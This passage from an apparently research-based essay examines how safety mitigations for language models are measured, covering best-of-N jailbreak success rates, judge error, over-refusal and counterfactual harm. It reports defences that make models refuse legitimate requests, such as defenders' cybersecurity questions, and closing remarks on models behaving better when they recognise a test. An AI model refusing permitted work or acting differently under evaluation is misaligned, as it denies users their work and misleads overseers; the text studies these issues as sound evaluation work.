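The first rate, 0.89, is close to the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts, while the second, 0.31, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but the gap between the two rates is poor evidence that it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the high rate came from the counting by generating 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At high temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more prompts moved from almost no chance of success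 to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the baseline from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. That comparison gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but tried the unmodified prompts only once, and they succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the unmodified prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the original comparison. The judges weren't identical, so the 5-point difference means little, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

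If a developer tests a mitigated model once per prompt but takes the comparator's rate from an older paper that allowed many attempts, the mitigation would look effective even if it did nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the code released with papers often leaves out how the rate was calculated. Readers can seldom correct such a comparison unless the evaluator logged every attempt.

### Why more attempts shrink the reduction

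Both systems may get the same number of attempts, and the number still affects the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a mitigation cuts the success rate per attempt from 5% to 1%.

| Attempts per goal | Success without mitigation | Success with mitigation | Relative reduction |
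|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost 0% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these reductions. Whichever row the developer reports, the mitigation raises the average number of attempts needed for a first success, which is 1/p, from 20 to 100. That increase may matter a great deal if attempts cost money or lead to bans, but very little if an attacker can automate them for free.

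The formula assumes that every goal has the same p, which is rarely true. Suppose a second mitigation makes 80% of goals impossible and leaves the other 20% at 5% per attempt. Its average success rate per attempt is also 1%, so a test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish it from the first mitigation. With 100 attempts per goal, success falls from 99.4% to 19.9% under the second mitigation, but only to 63.4% under the first.

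Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation between goals. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the attack success probability above.) For large N, the share of goals that remain unmet after N attempts is then approximately

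c × N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. A low α means that many goals have a success probability near zero, so extra attempts help less. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the previously unmet goals still unmet.

Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 attempts per goal and predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. The ranking of mitigations could also change with the number of attempts. The fitted parameters apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals, so a developer who uses this method should fit the parameters separately with and without the mitigation.

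Repeated attempts can expose failures that a single test misses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none succeeded by any of three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% by a check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model following a detailed rubric. One author's informal reading gave a share of about 42%.

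Some of that increase could come from judges' mistakes, which accumulate with more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, 50 attempts will produce at least one false success for 39.5% of goals. A mitigation that prevented every harmful output would therefore still appear to fail on about 40% of goals.

### When the mitigation changes the judge's errors

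A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If a share θ of outputs is truly harmful, the judge correctly flags TPR × θ of all outputs and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − θ). The expected measured rate is therefore

m = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

If the mitigation leaves TPR and FPR unchanged, subtracting the measured rate with the mitigation (m₁) from the rate without it (m₀) gives

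m₀ − m₁ = (TPR − FPR) × (θ₀ − θ₁)

The judge's errors then make the effect look smaller, but they can't reverse it as long as the judge is better than chance. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a real fall from 20% to 10% shows up as a fall from 22% to 13.5%.

The danger is that the mitigation changes the style of the outputs, and with it the error rates. Suppose the true rate stays at 20% and the FPR stays at 5%, but the new style makes harmful outputs harder to recognise, so the TPR falls from 90% to 60%. Then:

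- without the mitigation, m = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%
- with the mitigation, m = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 16%

The developer would report that harmful outputs fell by 27%, although none had disappeared.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that style can strongly influence judges. They gave 11 judge models pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology, and asked which was safer, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83, while Command R favoured the original by 49. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses moved its win rate by at most 15 points. These were pairwise comparisons, so they don't provide a true positive rate. But safety training often teaches models to apologise, and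 a judge with this bias could easily rate a response as safe when it apologises and then complies.

Even if a judge has the same overall accuracy on two systems, their measured rates of harmful output may not be comparable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both produce harmful outputs 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

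With those figures, an evaluator can rearrange the formula for m to recover the true rate:

θ = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and adds a confidence interval. In the example above, the correction gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 20% for the mitigated system, which is correct.

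But the correction works only with the right error rates. A developer who measured the TPR on the old system's outputs and reused it for the new one would calculate (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 12.9%. The corrected reduction would be 7.1 points, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from shared error rates grows as the difference between TPR and FPR shrinks, because the correction divides by that difference. When one judge graded biology answers from two models, the difference was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one such comparison, correcting with shared error rates made the less accurate model appear more accurate, with high confidence.

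The remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs from both systems, which can be expensive. With 100 harmful outputs, a TPR of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. To find those 100, people have to label about 500 random outputs if 20% are harmful, or about 5,000 if a mitigation cuts the true rate to 2%. More effective mitigations are therefore harder to check this way, although false positives matter more than misses when few harmful outputs remain.

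### How accurate are the judges?

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common jailbreak judges against human labels on two datasets. JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each, did best on both. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of responses in the first dataset and 95.2% in the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched on 89.5% and 93.0%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched on 85.5% of the second dataset. One reason for caution about the ranking is that the team that created JADES also produced the first dataset.

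The second dataset has 330 responses, of which people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge missed about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 30 others, for a total of 85. JADES missed about 6 and wrongly flagged about 10, for a total of 77. Both totals are fairly close to the human count because the errors partly cancel out, but how much they cancel depends on how many responses are harmful. If a mitigation cut the true rate from 22% to 2% and the error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would fall from 26% to 13% with the JailbreakBench judge and from 23% to 6% with JADES. The true reduction would be about 91%, but the measured reduction would be about 50% with the JailbreakBench judge and 76% with JADES.

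*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that they perform close to chance on average. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first dataset, but in this study its accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from which outputs people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, and the only harmless outputs left were ones that judge had wrongly flagged. The main accuracy tests also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The results therefore describe difficult cases and can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. Difficult cases matter most when an evaluator makes many attempts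 and records a success if any one of them works, since a single false alarm is then enough. The study did not test outputs from models with added defences, so it doesn't show how much a mitigation would change the judges' errors.

Judges also disagree because they apply different success criteria. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the check for refusal phrases counted one attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, the classifier in 62.7% and the language model with the rubric in 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two procedures and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing it or giving the attacker anything useful.

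No procedure was always the strictest. Another attack had a success rate of 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. An evaluator who picks a judge after seeing such results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

### Average harm and severe harm

Some evaluators score the severity of each response instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and must then choose how to summarise the scores. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence of the same name, which inserts punctuation into the user's prompt before the model receives it, with three existing defences on 33 models. A judge scored each response to a harmful request from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance), and each response to an ordinary question from 0 (no answer) to 10 (a full answer).

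| Defence | Mean score, harmful requests | Scores of 8–10 | Scores of 0–2 | Mean score, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 40.2% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 31.9% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 93.3% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz lowered the mean score by 33% and the share of responses in the top band by 46%. Both figures correctly summarize the same responses, but someone who reads only "harm fell by 46%" would not know which measure was used.

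For two of the other defences, even the direction of the effect depends on whether harm is measured by the mean score or by the share of responses in the top band. RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, lowered the mean by 17% but raised the top share by 2.9 points. Goal Prioritization, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, lowered the mean by 10% but raised the top share by 5 points. Both defences greatly increased the number of near-refusals and made middling scores rare. The share of responses scoring between 3 and 7 fell from 44% without a defence to 7% with RA-LLM.

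The better summary depends on the harm. If a partial answer is about half as dangerous as a complete one, the mean is reasonable. If only complete instructions are useful to an attacker, the top band matters more, and by that measure RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization made things slightly worse. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the scores.

These results also depend on the judge because Reš and colleagues used the same one to guide the automated search for where AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation and to score the final results. They used different prompts for the two stages, but the search could still have found insertions that this judge tends to score leniently. That would lower the TPR for the defended system only. They acknowledge this risk and leave a test with an independent judge to future work.

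### Refusals of harmless requests

Llama Guard had by far the lowest harm score in the table, but it also cut the score for ordinary questions from 8.62 to 1.10. Reš and colleagues caution that this may reflect how they set up Llama Guard. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so any claim about harmful outputs also needs a measure of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for analysing both outcomes together.

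Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured both for 11 defences on six models. The most effective defence, Self-Defend, cut the share of unsafe requests that Gemma accepted from 11% to zero. It also made Gemma refuse more than half of the safe requests in XSTest, the benchmark of alarming-sounding prompts that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used. A defence's results on one model often did not hold on another. PriorityGoal cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 18% to 7.5% on DeepSeek but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on Llama.

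The rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests the evaluator chooses. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that models with either of two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 12% of requests, and the same defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would conclude that these defences caused almost no over-refusal.

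Many wrongful refusals affect people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a competition in which participants defended computer systems against attack. All of the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such words.

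Reš and colleagues compare defences on both outcomes by adding the fall in the harm score to the change in the score for ordinary questions. AlcaTRAz scores 1.90, RA-LLM 0.79, Llama Guard −2.17 and Goal Prioritization −2.25. They note that weighting the two equally is a convention. If harm counted twice as much as helpfulness, Llama Guard would score 3.18, still behind AlcaTRAz at 4.07. If harm counted four times as much, Llama Guard would come first.

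The balance also depends on how many requests are harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter cut answers to harmful prompts by 70.8 percentage points and raised refusals of alarming but harmless ones by 9.6. If 500 of 1,000 alarming prompts were harmful, the filter would prevent about 354 harmful answers and cause 48 unnecessary refusals. If only 100 were harmful, it would prevent about 71 and cause about 86.

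## Can anyone say that a particular harmful output was prevented?

The reductions discussed so far are averages over many outputs, so they don't establish that a particular harmful output was prevented. Suppose a user asks a safety-trained model how to track a former partner's phone, and the model refuses. The developer may want to say that the training prevented a harmful response, but the model might have refused this request before the training too.

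With some mitigations, it is easy to check whether a particular harmful output was prevented. If a filter reads each finished response and blocks the harmful ones, the developer can open the log and see what the user would have received. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the developer can send the prompt to the model from before the safety training to see how it would have responded. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers notes that everyone accepts rerunning as a way to answer "what if" questions about a deterministic model. Developers can make a model at least approximately deterministic by setting the temperature to zero.

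At ordinary sampling temperatures, a developer can rerun the old model on a prompt only to estimate how often it responds harmfully. If 30 of 100 reruns are harmful, the rate is about 30%, but the developer still can't tell whether the user who sent the prompt would have received a harmful response.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as a ladder. Applied to a mitigation, they are:

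- Association: are logged responses less often harmful when the mitigation is on?
- Intervention: if the developer switches the mitigation on, do harmful responses become rarer?
- Counterfactual: this user got a refusal with the mitigation on, so would the response have been harmful with it off?

Evidence from one level does not settle questions on the level above. A randomised experiment answers the interventional question, but *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) notes that it generally can't refute a counterfactual claim about one individual.

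Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's causal ladder to refusals. A researcher who alters a model's activations and sees more refusals across a set of prompts has evidence about an intervention. The claim that the same alteration would have stopped a particular jailbreak is counterfactual, and they consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Random sampling makes verification even harder. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that, unless one assumes determinism, an individual's outcome under the other condition is a random variable, with no single value to learn.

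### Bounds on prevented and newly caused harm

Averages still limit how many harmful responses a mitigation can have prevented or caused. Suppose a randomised test finds that 20% of responses are harmful without the mitigation and 5% with it. Let h be the share that would be harmful with or without the mitigation. The mitigation then prevents harm in 20% − h of responses and newly causes it in 5% − h. Since h must be between 0% and 5%, the mitigation prevents harm in 15% to 20% of responses and newly causes it in 0% to 5%.

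| Assumption | Harmful either way | Prevented | Newly caused | Harmless either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mitigation never causes harm | 5% | 15% | 0% | 80% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 1% | 19% | 4% | 76% |
| No response is harmful either way | 0% | 20% | 5% | 75% |

All three rows fit the test results perfectly, so a larger test of the same kind would not help to choose between them. In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the harmful shares without and with the mitigation,

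max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share prevented ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

and the share newly caused is the share prevented minus (p₀ − p₁). Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, work through the same bounds for a treatment that raises recovery from 21% to 49%. It benefits between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%.

The range narrows to a single value if either rate is 0% or 100%. Dawid and Senn call this "a most unusual state of affairs" in medicine, but it is less unusual in software. If a filter blocks every response to some prompt, p₁ is zero for that prompt and the share prevented is exactly p₀.

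Assuming that the mitigation never causes harm, which statisticians call monotonicity, also fixes the value at 15%. The outcome model for the ten-prompt filter included this assumption, but it is much more doubtful for safety training or a new system prompt. For example, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested made Llama accept more unsafe requests. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, point out that monotonicity is generally untestable, since nobody can observe both outcomes on the same occasion.

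Data can refute it, though. Suppose the mitigation cuts harmful responses from 40% to 0% on half of the prompts and raises them from 0% to 10% on the other half. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but each half has a rate of zero in one condition, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. The mitigation prevents 20% and newly causes 5%, as in the bottom row of the table. A developer who reports results by type of prompt may therefore learn much more about prevented harm than one who only adds prompts.

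The same approach gives a fairly precise answer about the user who asked about tracking a phone. If the old model responds harmfully to that prompt 30% of the time and the new one 2% of the time, the new model is harmless in 98 runs out of 100, and the training prevented harm in between 28 and 30 of those 98. If this user received a harmless response, the chance that the training prevented a harmful one is therefore between 29% and 31%. It would be more accurate to say that the training probably made no difference on this occasion than to say that it prevented a harmful response.

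### Replaying the same randomness

Some researchers have tried to get a definite answer by holding the randomness fixed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use a mathematical device called the Gumbel-max trick. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and then picks a token at random, favouring high scores. One can get exactly the same probabilities by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the token with the highest total:

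next token = the token w with the largest score(w) + noise(w)

The model determines the scores but not the random noise, so a researcher can change the model and reuse the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues start with a text from the original model and draw noise values that would have produced it, so that at every step the token in the text has the highest sum of score and noise. They then alter the model and generate a new text with the same noise. Many noise values fit a given text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

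They used this method to look for side effects of changes to two models, GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. One change edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. On 500 sentences that began like randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, two such factual edits altered about 10% to 15% of the text. The other changes they tried, including steering and instruction tuning, altered more. On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome, often changing unrelated details too, and the rest left it in Paris. A developer could similarly take a harmful response from an old model and replay its noise in the safety-trained one.

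Many ways of separating the model from the noise fit the same probabilities, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose chance supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the response without the mitigation is harmful when u is below 0.20. With the mitigation, the response might be harmful when u is below 0.05, or when u is above 0.95. Both rules give a harmful response rate of 5%. Under the first rule, the mitigation prevents harmful outputs in 15% of responses and causes none. Under the second, it prevents them in 20% and causes them in 5%. When there are only two possible outputs, the Gumbel method is equivalent to the first rule, so it assumes monotonicity and can't establish it.

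Beckers makes this point with a two-outcome example in which the counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Beckers's more basic objection is that the Gumbel method replaces the model's own sampling process while treating the model as unchanged. Real systems use pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic. If the time is used as the seed, the counterfactual answer could differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, but that difference is of no interest to anyone. If we instead treat the system as sampling at random, as its designers intended, there is no hidden noise to replay.

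Under this intended interpretation, Beckers proves that the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" is the distribution of responses the model gives when run on the different prompt. The model's actual response to the original prompt is irrelevant. The proof covers a mitigation that adds a safety instruction to the prompt, but Beckers leaves changes to the model's parameters for future work.

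The Gumbel method can give different probabilities. In one example with three possible outputs, the changed prompt produces them with probabilities of 40%, 0% and 60%. The original prompt had produced the second output, which the changed prompt never produces. Beckers argues that we learn nothing from this about which of the other two would have replaced it, but the Gumbel method shifts their probabilities to 35% and 65%.

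Counting prevented harms by rerunning can also credit a change that has no effect on the harmful rate. Suppose a developer adds one irrelevant word to the system prompt, and the harmful rate on some prompt stays at 20%. If the runs with and without the word are independent, 16% of pairs (0.20 × 0.80) are harmful only without the word and 16% are harmful only with it. The developer could claim that the word had prevented 16 harmful responses in every 100. Replaying the noise would put both figures near zero if the word barely changed the scores.

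The better method depends on the purpose. Replaying reduces the effect of chance, which helps a researcher see which differences between two texts come from a change to the model. Beckers also cites work that uses it to compare models with fewer samples. But it requires control over the sampling process, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Rerunning works on any model a researcher can query, and it estimates a prompt's risk. It is also better for finding small changes to a prompt that lead to very different responses, because the Gumbel method tends to produce counterfactual responses close to the original.

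### Does anyone need the joint outcomes?

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued for decades that researchers should mostly do without such questions. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects that nobody can observe counterfactuals or check the assumptions about them, on which conclusions may depend. Dawid considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting what an intervention will do. Pearl (2000) began a reply, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, by recalling statistics' "many well-meaning crusades against threats from metaphysics".

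The practical case for Dawid's view is strong. A developer choosing between harmful rates of 20% and 5% should choose 5%, whichever row of the table is true. Dawid and Senn show that treating patients according to average effects, given what doctors know about each patient, maximises the number who recover. A rule that weighs counterfactual harm therefore leads to fewer recoveries if it reaches a different decision. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual approach.

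Pearl and Scott Mueller replied that averages can hide harm. In their example, a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points, but trial and observational data together show that it kills 21% of them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalysed the example by dividing the men according to whether they would have chosen the drug themselves. The drug lowered the death rate by 70 points among those who would have chosen it and raised it by 70 points among those who wouldn't. The averages within these groups reveal the harm and show who suffers it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, given the same data, the two approaches always agree on whether there is evidence of harm. The equivalent check for a mitigation is to look for types of prompts or users for which the rate of harmful outputs rises.

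Others keep counterfactuals but drop the idea that each person has a fixed outcome under each condition. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must fire either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun at themselves, each with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is obviously safer. Now apply a "first do no harm" rule that counts a death caused by switching guns as twice as bad as a life saved is good. If each gun's outcome is fixed in advance and independent of the other's, switching saves a life with probability 6/42 and costs one with probability 5/42. The value of switching is

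0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

so the rule absurdly recommends the six-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to treat the outcome under each gun as a probability of survival and apply the rule to the probabilities. The value becomes 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which favours switching.

They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes, which fail in people with two different genetic conditions. If the conditions independently affect one person in six and one in seven, the numbers are the same as before. But switching antidotes now kills particular people whom the old one would have saved, and one might reasonably object to that. The same distinction applies to mitigations. If a new model has a lower harmful rate on every prompt, the "newly caused" harms are bad luck in sampling. But if it does worse for, say, people who write in Greek, those users have a legitimate complaint even if the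 average improves.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends rules that weigh the two outcomes together. It applies the roulette numbers to a judge choosing between releasing people after arrest and imposing cash bail. If released, 5/6 avoid rearrest, and with cash bail, 6/7 do. Preferring release no longer seems absurd, because bail is costly. The paper also notes that the roulette result assumes the outcomes are independent.

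*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise that makes independence the general rule once a model includes every real cause of the outcome. Dawid had briefly suggested this before. Beckers thinks the condition is most realistic for systems that people have built, including AI systems. On this view, the share of harm prevented on a given prompt is p₀ × (1 − p₁), and the overall share is the average over prompts. That gives a definite number, but the example of the irrelevant word shows why it would be a poor measure of a mitigation's benefit.

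According to *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), researchers can still estimate average effects in the usual ways, under appropriate conditions, even when each individual's outcomes are random.

### Which published claims need more than averages?

Most published claims aren't about particular outputs. OpenAI's 65% reduction in bad responses and the 70.8-point drop from Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter both compare rates. The danger is that people later apply these figures to individual cases. In a discussion below the blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), Gelman complains that statisticians, Gelman included, insist that they can estimate only an average effect and then treat it as if it applied to individuals.

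Counts of "harms prevented" need more care. Suppose a company produces a million responses with the mitigation on, which lowers the rate of harmful responses from 20% to 5%. The company can claim "about 150,000 fewer harmful responses" from these averages alone. It can also claim "at least 150,000 prevented", because 15% is the lower bound on the share prevented. To claim "exactly 150,000 prevented" or "no response became worse", it would have to assume monotonicity. Cognetti and Krishnamachari did not need this assumption to count 510 prevented answers, because they had the unfiltered responses.

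Even Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are most needed for claims about who or what caused a particular harm. Dawid and Musio discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. Courts often ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Similar questions could arise if a company left out a mitigation and a user came to harm.

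If the harmful rate is 20% without the mitigation and 5% with it, at least 15 of every 20 harmful responses would have been harmless with the mitigation. So if the user's case resembles those in the test, the probability that the mitigation would have prevented the harmful response is at least 75%. In general, the lower bound is 1 − p₁/p₀, where p₀ is the rate without the mitigation and p₁ the rate with it. This bound exceeds one half, the usual standard in civil cases, whenever the mitigation more than halves the rate. A smaller reduction doesn't clear the company, because the probability could still be above one half. With rates of 7.5% and 5%, it could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

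## Does a result on test prompts hold in deployment?

Those probabilities apply to a real user only if the rates measured in the test also hold outside it. Most mitigation claims depend on a similar assumption. A developer measures a fall in harmful outputs on a list of prompts. Readers want to know whether that result extends to similar prompts, to what people type into the deployed product, and to harm in the world, and each extension needs its own assumption.

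### From the test prompts to similar prompts

Evaluators often report a single score that could measure either of two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all potential questions similar to those.

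The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often nearly equal, but their uncertainty differs. Chance variation between runs is the only source of error in the estimate of benchmark accuracy, while the estimate of generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark could have contained different questions.

The distinction also applies to harmful outputs. Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that the response to prompt i is harmful under condition a. The benchmark effect of a mitigation is the average of pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0) over the tested prompts, and the generalized effect is the average of the same difference over the population of prompts that the tested prompts represent.

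Suppose a developer tests 100 prompts, each of which draws a harmful response 40% of the time without the mitigation. The mitigation eliminates harmful responses to half of the prompts and does nothing for the other half, so the benchmark effect is −20 percentage points. The standard error of the estimate depends on which effect the developer wants to know:

| Runs per prompt, each condition | Standard error, benchmark effect | Standard error, generalized effect |
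|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

With enough runs on the same prompts, the developer can estimate the benchmark effect almost exactly. The error in the generalized effect never falls below 2 points, however, because the mitigation works on some prompts and not on others. The developer needs more prompts to learn how common each kind is.

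Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating this uncertainty on simulated data and on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their paper, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a mitigation could have a clear effect on the tested prompts but an uncertain effect on prompts like them.

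Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, an established method that evaluators of AI rarely use. Adapted to a mitigation, it could take this form:

log[pᵢ(a) / (1 − pᵢ(a))] = μ + τa + uᵢ + vᵢa

The left side is the log-odds of a harmful response. On the right, μ is the log-odds for a typical prompt without the mitigation, and τ is the mitigation's typical effect. For prompt i, uᵢ is the difference from μ and vᵢ is the difference from τ. The model treats the u and v terms as random draws, usually from a normal distribution. If that assumption is about right, the method gives similar estimates of generalized performance with narrower intervals. It would be a poor choice for the 100 prompts above, because the effects on them fall into two clusters.

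A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks, simple tables and logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. Similarly, a 20% rate of harmful outputs could mean that a fifth of the prompts always elicit a harmful output or that every prompt elicits one a fifth of the time.

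To extend a result to similar prompts, a developer has to assume that the tested prompts resemble a random sample of those similar prompts. This is often doubtful for lists of harmful prompts. A list with ten wordings of each of ten requests may be closer to a sample of ten than of a hundred. People also cannot easily tell which prompts will be similar for a model. On a benchmark of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

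### A different mix of prompts

Real use also involves a different mix of prompts. Suppose a mitigation cuts harmful responses by 30 points for direct requests and by 5 points for long role-play conversations. If 80% of the test consists of direct requests, the measured effect is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points

If only 20% of the harmful requests in deployment are direct, the effect there is

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points

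Statisticians call this adjustment transport, because it carries a result from the population studied to the target population. It works only if the effect on each type of request is the same in both populations and the test includes every type that matters in deployment. For example, reweighting results from short English prompts can't show how a mitigation performs in long conversations in Greek. The developer also needs to know the mix of requests in deployment, which outsiders usually don't know.

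### When the model recognises a test

Reweighting fails if a model treats the same request differently in a test and in real use. Let Y(a, c) be the outcome under condition a in context c, which is either a test or live use. Then there are two estimands:

- test effect = E[Y(1, test) − Y(0, test)]
- deployment effect = E[Y(1, live) − Y(0, live)]

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, but this makes a mitigation's effect in tests differ from its effect in deployment only if the mitigation changes the gap between test and deployment behaviour. If the rate of harmful outputs is 5 percentage points lower in tests than in deployment, both with and without the mitigation, the 5 points cancel out. If the mitigation instead cuts the rate from 20% to 5% in tests but from 22% to 18% in deployment, the gap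 grows from 2 points to 13, and the effect is −15 points in tests but −4 in deployment.

A mitigation can lower the rate of harmful outputs on test prompts by making the model less inclined to produce them, or by making it better at recognising tests or more likely to change its behaviour when it recognises one.

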